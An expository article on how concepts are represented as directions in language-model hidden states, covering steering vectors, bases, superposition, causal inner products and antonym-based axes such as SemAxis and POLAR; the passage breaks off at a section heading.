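# Choosing basis directions and finding opposites in the representation space of language models

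## Vectors inside a language model and how steering uses them

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The model computes these probabilities using vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Many concepts people use to describe text, such as sentiment, truth or a speaker's kindness, appear to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Researchers detect a concept by measuring how far a vector lies along its direction. They can also change the model's output by adding a direction to its vectors while it runs, which is called steering. A direction often has two named ends, such as kind and cruel, and several such directions resemble the axes of a map.

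### From a sentence to a score for every next word

A language model first splits a sentence such as "The nurse was kind" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In this example, we treat each word as one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector, called the token embedding, does not depend on context, so "kind" gets the same vector in "The nurse was kind" and "a new kind", although it is an adjective in the first and a noun in the second.

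A model is a stack of layers. The vector at each token position starts as the embedding, and each layer computes updates and adds them to it. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state (some papers say "activation"), and it is the sum of the embedding and all the updates so far. Elhage and colleagues named this running total the residual stream in 2021, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses their term. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

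Two kinds of component compute the updates. Feed-forward networks process each position on its own, while attention heads move information between positions. A head has access only to the current position and those before it (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). According to *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), each head multiplies hidden states by learned matrices to obtain a "query", a "key" and a "value" for each position. The match between the query at the current position and the keys at the others determines how much weight each position gets. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by one more matrix and adds the result to the current hidden state. In the example, a head working at "kind" can bring in information from "nurse" and "was", which makes the hidden state there different from the one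 that "a new kind" would produce. The hidden state at "nurse" contains nothing about "kind", because only the last position has access to the whole sentence.

The prediction therefore comes from the last position. The model has another vector for each token in its vocabulary, stored as a column of the unembedding matrix. Multiplying the final hidden state by a token's column gives that token's score, or logit, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

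### Length, dot product, cosine similarity and projection

Two dimensions are enough to show the geometry. Let v = (0.8, 0.6) be a direction from cruel to kind, and let a = (3, 1) and b = (−1, 2) be hidden states from two texts.

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives about 3.16 for a, 2.24 for b and exactly 1 for v. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

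a · v = 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0

b · v = −1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.4

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between them and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Cosine similarity with the cruel–kind axis is 0.95 for a and 0.18 for b. The projection of a hidden state on a direction is its dot product with the unit vector in that direction. The projection on the cruel–kind axis is 3.0 for a and 0.4 for b.

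Two standard tools find directions in real data. A linear probe is a direction that a researcher fits to labelled examples so that the projection of a hidden state onto it predicts the label. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds, without labels, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

### The linear representation hypothesis

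*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that language models encode high-level concepts as linear directions. The idea dates back to at least 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found regular offsets between word vectors. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the familiar example that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". A single offset therefore represents gender across many pairs of words.

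There is also a theoretical reason to expect linear structure in general, though it doesn't settle how any particular concept is encoded. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) used a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction to show that the training objective and the tendencies of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) together promote linear encoding. They confirmed some of the theory's predictions on LLaMA-2. Some concepts need more than one direction, such as the days of the week and the months, which models arrange in circles (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*).

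In practice, the hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that a concept can be read along a direction, meaning that projections onto the direction separate texts that show the concept from texts that do not. The second is that the model uses the direction, meaning that its later computation depends on it, so removing it changes the output. The third is that the direction steers the model, meaning that adding it changes the output in the intended way. Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence for all three.

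*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares the features a truth probe reads with those that affect the model's answers, using Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under instructions to answer deceptively. The team split the model's hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds hidden states from a few active features out of a large learned set). They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's True/False answer responds to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features from the probe's list alone flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the team ranked features on one half of the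 data and tested on the other. The experiment covers only one probe in one model.

In the small model Llama-3.2-1B, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a cleaner split between features that feed a probe and features that feed the output. Removing those that fed only the probe never changed the model's top prediction, whereas removing those that fed only the output changed it every time and left the probe's score near its baseline. This sharp division is partly expected, because both sets exclude the features that the probe and the output share. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found a related gap using paired questions about whether one thing causes another or the reverse. The models' hidden states encoded the causal direction, but their Yes/No answers did not reflect it.

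Even if a model uses a site, steering there may not control its behavior. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) verified a site's causal role and found that adding a direction there had an effect that grew steadily with the size of the added vector but remained smaller than the researchers needed.

Even when a concept can be both read and steered, the best direction for reading it may not be the best for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The range ran from the plain difference between the average hidden states of two classes to a direction that adjusts for how widely examples of the same class vary. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. With the best reading directions, a random example with the concept scored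 above a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the plain difference. Yet for truthfulness, the best reading direction had only 21–64% of the plain difference's effect on the model's answers. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, so how much steering effect is lost by using the best reading direction depends on the concept.

A probe can gain accuracy from any variation that accompanies a concept, even if a push along it has no effect. Yao and colleagues also give a geometric reason to distinguish probes from pushes. A push is a displacement and a probe is a rule for computing a score, so a change of units affects them differently. If the scale of the first coordinate in the example above is doubled, the hidden state a becomes (6, 1) and a push along v becomes (1.6, 0.6), but the probe's weights become (0.4, 0.6), which keeps the score of a at 3.0.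 Using one list of numbers as both a push and a probe therefore assumes a particular geometry, as does every cosine similarity.

Projections onto a direction can also change with context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B on yes/no questions. When a prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and gave a few reversed answers, the false answers to new questions moved to the factual side. The team then refitted the direction so that this trick no longer affected it. Over longer role-play conversations, projections for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the conversation's topic still flipped. A projection therefore has its stated meaning only on text similar to the text used to fit the direction.

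### The steering formula

Steering replaces a hidden state h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering coefficient, is a signed number. With α = 2, the state b = (−1, 2) from the example becomes (0.6, 3.2). Its projection on the cruel–kind axis rises from 0.4 to 2.4, and its projection on the direction at right angles, (−0.6, 0.8), stays at 2.2. A negative α moves the state toward cruel. All this is arithmetic and holds for any vector whatever; what the later layers make of the new state is an empirical matter. A common way to obtain v is to subtract the average hidden state of examples without a concept from the average of examples with it.

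Steering requires choosing a layer, the token positions and a coefficient. The layer determines how much computation happens before the change and how much is left to respond to it. Middle layers are a common choice. For example, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered at layer 15 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. One can add the vector at every token or only from the end of the prompt onward. Steering more positions can make the text worse. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that, in tests on Gemma 2 2B, repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model) both rose as the share of steered positions grew.

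Steering coefficients do not carry over from one model to another, because hidden states differ in scale. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in LLaMA and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, which means a typical spread of about 0.1 in LLaMA and roughly 63 to 84 in Gemma. A push large enough to overwhelm LLaMA's hidden state would therefore barely change Gemma's, so they set the size of the push as a fraction of the hidden state's length.

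A very large coefficient makes the generated text incoherent, as the two-dimensional example helps explain. With α = 50, the state b becomes (39, 32), whose cosine similarity with v is 0.999. The component at right angles to v is still 2.2, but that is now only about 4% of the vector's length. A typical model rescales each hidden state to a standard size before the next part of the model processes it, so everything else in the vector (topic, grammar, the preceding words) shrinks almost to nothing. The later layers then compute from vectors unlike any that occurred in training.

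The measurements fit this account. Bas and Novak steered toward 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 grade the output. Expression of the target trait typically peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the top of the range. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) similarly reports that, across seven types of question, larger coefficients produced more of the intended type but less fluent text. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that coherence collapsed sooner when the researchers amplified a trait than when they pushed the model toward neutral.

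Changing a token embedding differs from changing a hidden state in a middle layer, even though both vectors have the same number of entries. Changing the embedding amounts to changing the input word, which every layer then processes. Changing the hidden state at layer 15 leaves the work of the earlier layers in place and alters a vector that already combines the word with its context. An axis between the embeddings of "kind" and "cruel" therefore describes two vocabulary entries, while an axis from middle-layer hidden states can describe how a speaker behaves over a whole passage. The two axes may not align, and Yao and colleagues argue that carrying a direction from one point in a model to another requires an explicit map between the two points.

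The steering formula needs only one direction. For several named directions, such as kind–cruel, honest–deceptive and calm–angry, to serve as coordinates that also control the model, two more things would have to be true. The projections would have to locate a hidden state the way coordinates locate a place on a map, and steering along one axis would have to change the output on that axis without changing it on the others.

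## What makes a set of directions a coordinate system

A set of directions is a basis of a space if every vector in the space can be written as a sum of multiples of those directions in exactly one way. A space of d dimensions has many bases, and each contains exactly d directions. In an orthogonal basis, every two directions meet at a right angle, like east and north on a map. In an overcomplete set, there are more than d directions and every vector can be written as a sum of their multiples in infinitely many ways.

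### Projections and expansion coefficients

Take a two-dimensional space in which a = (1, 0) runs from cruel to kind and b = (0.6, 0.8) runs from deceptive to honest. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. They form a basis, but not an orthogonal one. The hidden state h = (1, 1) has a projection of 1 on a and 1.4 on b. Adding 1 × a and 1.4 × b gives (1.84, 1.12), though, which is not h. The sum that does give h is

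h = 0.25a + 1.25b

and the numbers 0.25 and 1.25 are the expansion coefficients of h. The projections are larger because the axes overlap. The projection on a includes 0.6 of whatever lies along b, so it comes to 0.25 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 1, and three quarters of this "kindness" score comes from honesty. Projections always equal expansion coefficients only if the axes have length 1 and are at right angles.

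The overlap also affects steering. Adding a to h raises the projection on a by 1 and the projection on b by 0.6. A vector that raises the projection on a by 1 and leaves b alone must have a dot product of 1 with a and 0 with b. The only such vector here is w = (1, −0.75), which is 1.25 times as long as a. For any two axes of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the shortest vector that does this is

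w = (a − cb) / (1 − c²)

The numerator is a minus its projection on b, and its length is √(1 − c²), so dividing by 1 − c² gives w a length of 1/√(1 − c²). This length is 1.25 for c = 0.6, about 2.3 for c = 0.9 and about 7.1 for c = 0.99. Isolating one of two nearly parallel axes therefore takes a very large push, and large pushes tend to make the text incoherent. With more than two axes, c² becomes the share of a's squared length that lies in the space the other axes span, so many small overlaps can require as large a push as one large overlap.

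The vector w also gives the expansion coefficient of h on a, which is the dot product of w and h, 0.25. Adding a to h raises that coefficient to 1.25 and leaves the coefficient on b unchanged. So a push along a changes honesty if honesty means the projection on b, but not if it means the expansion coefficient on b. Which meaning matters depends on how the model's later layers compute honesty. The push changes the result if they take a dot product with b, but not if they take a dot product with (0, 1.25), which is at right angles to a.

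### Four demands on a meaningful basis

A mathematical basis can be useless to a person, so people who ask for a "meaningful" one usually want more. They may want readability, so that a person can say what a high or low value on each axis stands for, or independence, so that one value can change while the others stay the same. They may also want coverage, which means that the axes together reach every vector, so any difference between two hidden states shows up in the values. Or they may want the model to use the axes, which means that its later computation depends on the values along them.

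A set of directions can easily meet one of these demands and fail another. Principal components cover the space and are orthogonal by construction, but one component may mix several topics, and a large variance does not show that later layers use it. Fifty antonym axes may all be readable, but in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers they leave at least 4,046 dimensions undescribed. The model may also make little use of a readable axis, since some directions have almost no effect on the output.

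Whether two directions are independent depends on the concepts as well as the vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) calls two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of gender and language, so male–female and English–French are separable. English–French and English–Russian are not, because changing a word from English to French means it can't also be changed to Russian. Kindness and honesty would qualify, since a remark can be kind and deceptive or cruel and honest. Kind–cruel and gentle–harsh would barely qualify, whichever axes are chosen.

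### Are the stored coordinates special?

Every hidden state already comes with an orthogonal basis, namely the coordinates in which the computer stores it. If each of those coordinates had its own meaning, nobody would need to construct axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, describe why theory predicts that they have none, or in their terms that the hidden state has "no privileged basis". For rotations, the argument goes as follows:

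1. Each attention head and feed-forward network takes its input from the hidden state through a learned matrix and adds its output back through another learned matrix.
2. One can rotate every hidden state by the same rotation R and compensate in the weights. The output matrices get an extra factor R, and the input matrices get a factor that undoes R.
3. Every component then computes with the same numbers as before, so the model assigns the same probabilities to every text.
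4. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it does not favour the original coordinates over the rotated ones.
5. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean more than a random direction does.

In the example, a quarter turn sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so h becomes (−1, 1) and b becomes (−0.8, 0.6). The coordinates change, but the deceptive–honest axis turns along with everything else, and the projection of h on b is still 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a meaningful basis, but it implies that researchers must find one from the model's behaviour or weights and can't expect to read it off the stored numbers.

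One objection is that normalisation, which rescales the hidden state before each component, can depend on the choice of coordinates. LayerNorm, an older method, does depend on it, because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation leaves unchanged. The learned factors that follow can merge into the next matrix. *ARO* (2026) explains that the symmetry is then exact, provided that the same rotation applies to the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix. Stretching one coordinate would change the root mean square, so in such models the argument covers rotations but not every invertible map. Elhage and colleagues confirmed the rotation symmetry on a trained model with 200 million parameters, where random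 rotations changed the loss far less than a different random seed did.

Element-wise nonlinearities give the entries inside a feed-forward network a privileged basis, but the argument for the hidden state still holds because learned matrices separate it from those entries on both sides. The network applies a nonlinear function to each entry of an internal vector separately, so rotating the vector before the function can give a different result from rotating it afterwards. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which a quarter turn sends to (0, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, it gives (1, 1), which the function leaves unchanged. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026), a paper on optimisers, proved that an entry-by-entry function commutes with all rotations only if it is linear.

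The queries and keys of an attention head have even more freedom than the hidden state. In plain dot-product attention, any invertible map of the queries preserves the match scores if the keys change to compensate. Yao and colleagues point out that cosine similarities between keys can therefore change while the model's output stays the same. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so it could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. Rotary position encodings, a common way to mark word order, reduce this freedom, but the cosine similarities can still change.

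Only the objection about optimisers has experimental support. The training objective may not depend on the choice of coordinates, but the updates made by Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, do, because Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a comparison between training a network as it is and rotating its parameters, training it and rotating it back. Plain gradient descent produces the same model either way, but Adam produces a different one. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started identical except for a rotation inside each attention head. With Adam, the two models diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

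The effect is visible in the hidden states of the 200-million-parameter model, where Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few entries are far larger than the rest. Kurtosis was well above 3 in the stored coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They suspected Adam but had not proved it.

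Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained small GPT-2 models with different optimisers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (another optimiser that scales each weight separately) and about 3 with gradient descent. The gradient descent model also predicted text worst, so its low kurtosis might only reflect poor training. But their variant of Adam, which computes its scaling in rotated coordinates, also lowered kurtosis to about 3, with no loss of performance.

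It is less clear whether models benefit from the stored coordinates. Elhage and colleagues inserted fixed rotations between the hidden state and the components during training, and the models performed as well as the baseline. Yet *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model performed significantly worse when trained with Adam on rotated parameters. The results are compatible because the second experiment mixed weights from across the network, while the first rotated only the hidden states.

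Privileged coordinates are not necessarily interpretable, either. The extreme values appear in the same coordinates whatever the text is, and Kaul and colleagues suspect they are a meaningless by-product of the optimiser.

### More features than dimensions

A basis has room for only d directions, and a language model may well represent more than d concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by giving features (the separate properties it represents) overlapping directions. In the form that Yao and colleagues use, a hidden state is

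h = h₀ + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

where h₀ is a constant vector, each w is a feature direction and each x is the strength of that feature. If n is greater than d, the directions cannot form a basis, because at least one of them is a combination of the others.

If we add a third axis e = (0, 1) to the example, h equals both a + e and 0.25a + 1.25b, so its coefficients are no longer unique. Isolated steering also becomes impossible. Only the zero vector has a dot product of 0 with both b and e, so any push that raises the projection on a also changes the projection on b, e or both. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with three concepts that can vary freely in three dimensions. If a model represents them in two dimensions, no inner product can make all three orthogonal.

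Overlaps between directions are tolerable in a high-dimensional space because they are usually small. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096. The number of nearly orthogonal directions the space can hold grows exponentially with d. If 50 other features with random directions are active at strength 1, they typically change the projection on a given feature by about 0.11. With 4,000 active, the change would be about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

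This sparsity also helps us choose among descriptions of the same vector. The vector (0.6, 0.8) can be written as b alone or as 0.6a + 0.8e, and we choose b if we prefer fewer active features. Sparse autoencoders use this preference to find feature directions, some of which may point in opposite directions along one line. Yao and colleagues caution that sparsity reduces the ambiguity but does not generally remove it. A few chosen axes can still form a basis of the subspace they span, even when the model's full set of features cannot be a basis of the whole space.

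### Angles depend on the inner product

The dot product is one of many inner products, the functions that define lengths and angles in a space. Any inner product has the form

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The ordinary dot product is the case in which M is the identity matrix. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) notes that measuring cosines after a linear map D is the same as using M = DᵀD on the original vectors.

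If the map doubles the second coordinate, b becomes (0.6, 1.6) and h becomes (1, 2). The cosine similarity of a and b falls from 0.6 to 0.35, but h is still 0.25a + 1.25b. Any invertible linear map preserves expansion coefficients, though it can change angles. The table follows the classification by Yao and colleagues and adds expansion coefficients.

| Change of coordinates | What stays the same | What can change |
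|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Lengths, angles, subspaces, expansion coefficients | Individual coordinates |
| Rotation and uniform rescaling | Angles, subspaces, expansion coefficients | Lengths |
| Any invertible linear map | Subspaces, expansion coefficients | Lengths and angles |

Any basis is orthogonal under some inner product. For a and b, the matrix M with rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125) defines an inner product under which both axes have length 1 and their inner product is 0. Orthogonality is therefore informative only if M comes from a separate source, or if one M makes many more pairs of concepts orthogonal than were used to choose it.

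### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose such a source. They start from the last step of a language model, where the probability of the next word y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). Here λ(x) is the final hidden state and γ(y) is the word's column of the unembedding matrix. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves these probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it does not determine the angles between the γ vectors.

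They therefore require causally separable concepts to be orthogonal, and call any inner product that meets this requirement a causal inner product. A concept's direction γ_W comes from pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". The direction for steering, λ_W, must have a positive dot product with γ_W and a dot product of 0 with the direction of every separable concept. The same condition gave w above. Under a causal inner product with matrix M, the steering direction is Mγ_W. With the M from the example, multiplying a by M gives (1, −0.75), which is w.

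To estimate M, Park and colleagues use the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, Cov(γ), which records how much those vectors vary in each direction across the vocabulary. Their formula is

⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Multiplying each vector by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) whitens the vocabulary, giving it equal variance in every direction and no correlations between coordinates. The ordinary dot product of the whitened vectors equals the causal inner product of the original vectors.

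The derivation assumes that a causal inner product exists and that there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. It also assumes that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word picked uniformly from the vocabulary, so that learning that a word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. These assumptions still leave d numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for that choice.

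They tested the formula on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including grammatical forms, gender and pairs of languages. For every concept except thing–part, word pairs aligned with the direction computed from the other pairs much better than random pairs did. The directions for most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal. In the steering test, adding the male–female direction to the final hidden state after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word at a coefficient of 0.2. Adding the same direction in other contexts raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but didn't change the relative probability of "King" and "king". No layers follow the final hidden state, so this tests the unembedding matrix and doesn't show how later layers would respond to a change in the middle of the model.

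The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, which surprised the researchers. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still did this, but the ordinary dot product did not.

### What whitening can and cannot establish

A follow-up by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the framework to more than 900 concepts, many of which, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) challenged the evidence. They ran the follow-up's code on nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and found the same near-orthogonality. It also appeared between joy and sadness, and even with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

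Golechha and colleagues argue that whitening pushes word vectors apart whatever the words mean. If the vocabulary had no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening could make them all exactly orthogonal, and any invented categories would pass the test. Real vocabularies are larger, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. They therefore argue that inner products count as evidence only if they are clearly smaller than 1/√d.

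This objection is convincing against near-orthogonality as evidence, but weaker against the values that were not near zero. Under the causal inner product, English–French overlapped strongly with French–German and French–Spanish but hardly with German–Spanish, which does not involve French, and chance would not produce that pattern. Golechha and colleagues also go too far when they argue that a transformation that makes opposites orthogonal rules out steering in both directions. Joy and sadness are separate category vectors in their test, and the difference between them still points from one to the other.

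Two other results bear on whether whitening is useful, which is a separate question from what orthogonality proves. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on an unwhitened unembedding matrix learned no coherent features. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found that, in all 17 models tested, concept directions in hidden states overlapped less with the highest-variance directions than random directions did. Whitening hidden states by their own covariance would therefore amplify the parts of the space where concepts lie.

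But whitening also amplifies noise in the low-variance directions. For the image encoder CLIP, *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) calculates that the leading 95 of 768 directions account for about two thirds of an embedding's squared length before whitening and only 12% after it.

Whitening also does not determine a basis. As *Neural Multivariate Regression* (2025) explains, rotating whitened data leaves it white, so infinitely many whitening transformations exist. They all give the same angles between vectors but different axes.

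Park and colleagues derived their inner product only for the final hidden state and the unembedding matrix, and left intermediate layers, where most steering happens, to future work. In a model with RMSNorm, the known freedom in those layers consists of rotations and uniform rescaling. These preserve ordinary cosine similarity, though it does not necessarily track meaning. The method is also limited by its use of word pairs. Nguyen and Leng point out that no pair of single words captures truthfulness, and that "king" and "queen" could also stand for words beginning with k and q, or for neighbouring cards in a deck. They build concept directions from hidden states instead, and treat the geometry as a choice, trying both the ordinary dot product and the whitening matrix.

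## Building axes from pairs of antonyms

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire that measures what a word connotes. Respondents rate a word such as "love" on seven-step scales between opposite adjectives, such as warm–cold or fair–unfair. A mark near one end means they strongly associate the word with that adjective, and a mark in the middle means they don't clearly associate it with either. The ratings give each word a position in a space where each axis is a named pair of opposites. When Osgood's group analysed many scales together, they found the same three factors across dozens of cultures: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). Evaluation accounted for most of the variation, so many scales with different names measured much the same thing.

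Researchers can compute such ratings from word vectors, without respondents. Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate today's language models, learn one fixed vector for each word from the words that occur near it. Subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" gives an axis, and any other word's position along it serves as a rating. *SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) built 732 such axes from antonym pairs in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, keeping only pairs that most crowdworkers considered opposites. It scored each word by its cosine similarity with the axis.

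### The POLAR framework

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, went further and replaced the original coordinates of a word with coordinates on antonym axes. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose antonym pairs. They took 1,468 pairs from existing linguistic datasets.
2. For each pair, subtract one word's vector from the other's to obtain a difference vector.
3. If there are too many axes, select a subset.
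4. Find the multiples of the difference vectors that add up to the word's original vector. These multiples are the new coordinates.

If the difference vectors are the columns of a matrix D and w is the original vector, the last step solves Dx = w for x with

x = D⁺w

where D⁺ is the pseudoinverse of D, a substitute for the inverse that also exists when D is not square. The new coordinates are therefore expansion coefficients, whereas SemAxis scores are projections divided by the word vector's length. The original vectors had 300 entries, so 1,468 difference vectors form an overcomplete set, and the pseudoinverse picks the shortest of the many solutions. With fewer than 300 axes there is usually no exact solution, and it gives the closest approximation.

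As a result, a word's score on one axis depends on which other axes are in the set. In the earlier two-dimensional example, h = (1, 1) had coefficients of 0.25 on the cruel–kind axis and 1.25 on the deceptive–honest axis. If we add a third axis, (0, 1), the pseudoinverse changes these to 0.58 and 0.70 and gives the new axis 0.44. The cruel–kind coefficient more than doubles, although neither h nor the cruel–kind axis has changed.

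The method breaks down when the number of axes is close to 300, because some axes are then almost linear combinations of the others and separating them requires very large coefficients. Mathew and colleagues left axis counts near 300 out of their plots. They also compared three ways to select a subset of axes: at random, by how much the vocabulary varies along each axis, and by a greedy search for axes orthogonal to those already chosen. Random selection was worse only when the subset was small. The greedy search formula averages signed dot products, so large positive and negative overlaps can cancel out and make a redundant axis look orthogonal.

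The team tested whether the new coordinates lose information by using them in place of the original vectors in standard language tasks. The table gives some of the results. The similarity rows show the rank correlation between cosine similarities and human ratings, and the other rows show accuracy.

| Task | Word2Vec | Word2Vec with POLAR | GloVe | GloVe with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian or atheist news article | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
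| Type of question | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| Sentiment | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Word analogies | 0.740 | 0.704 | 0.751 | 0.727 |
| Word similarity (SimLex-999) | 0.442 | 0.433 | 0.374 | 0.455 |
| Word relatedness (WS353-R) | 0.635 | 0.554 | 0.600 | 0.683 |

The similar classification accuracy does not show that the axes are meaningful. Multiplying the new coordinates by D gives back the original vector, so a classifier has the same information either way and should perform similarly. Differences between random pairs of words would also preserve that information, provided they span the space.

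The similarity scores change because the new coordinates change the angles between words. When the axes span the space, the dot product of two POLAR vectors equals an inner product of the original vectors with M = (DDᵀ)⁻¹. This is a form of whitening, based on antonym differences instead of the vocabulary. The gains with GloVe may therefore come mostly from the whitening rather than from the names of the axes.

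Mathew and colleagues tested interpretability more directly with human judges. For each of 100 words, they showed three annotators the five axes with the largest coefficients and five from the bottom half of the ranking, and each annotator picked the five that best described the word. The annotators' top choice was among POLAR's top five in 88% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. All five matched in 9% of cases, compared with 0.5% by chance. Annotators agreed with one another on only 2.4 axes on average, so the match could hardly have been much better. But the test was fairly easy, because the alternatives were axes on which the word scored low.

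The individual results are mixed. The top axes for "phone" include mobile–stationary, but also fix–science and dumb–philosophical. The last two pairs are not opposites in any ordinary sense, but subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a direction for any two words.

### Why one pair is a poor axis

An and colleagues measured how much the choice of words matters. They combined ten positive and ten negative words into 100 pairs, built an axis from each pair and used it to separate positive from negative words in a sentiment dictionary. They scored each axis by AUC, the percentage chance that a random positive word scores higher than a random negative one. The average was 78.2. The best pair, good–bad, scored 92.4, while happy–evil scored only 67.2.

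We can think of each difference vector as the sum of a part that all the pairs share and a part specific to that pair. For example, "happy" and "evil" differ in sentiment, but also in whether they describe a mood or moral character. Suppose the specific part is twice as long as the shared part and at right angles to it. A single difference vector then has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the shared direction. If the specific parts of ten pairs are also at right angles to one another, the average of the ten difference vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.85, because averaging shrinks the specific component and leaves the shared part unchanged.

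Averaging several words at each pole only works if their errors are independent. An and colleagues added the ten nearest neighbours of each pole word, which raised the average AUC only to 80.6 and the minimum to just above 71. Neighbours of "evil" are probably about moral character too, so averaging them does not remove that error. With all ten hand-picked words at each pole, SemAxis reached 92.2. Using the most extreme words from two published sentiment dictionaries gave only 77.8 and 67.5, so a larger set does not help if its words are poorly chosen.

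Nearest neighbours can also belong to the wrong sense of a word. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) gives the example of a SemAxis axis between "green" and "experienced". "Green" should mean "inexperienced", but its nearest neighbours include "red". Averaging "green" with these neighbours makes that pole represent colour, so the axis no longer measures experience.

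### Opposites occur in similar contexts

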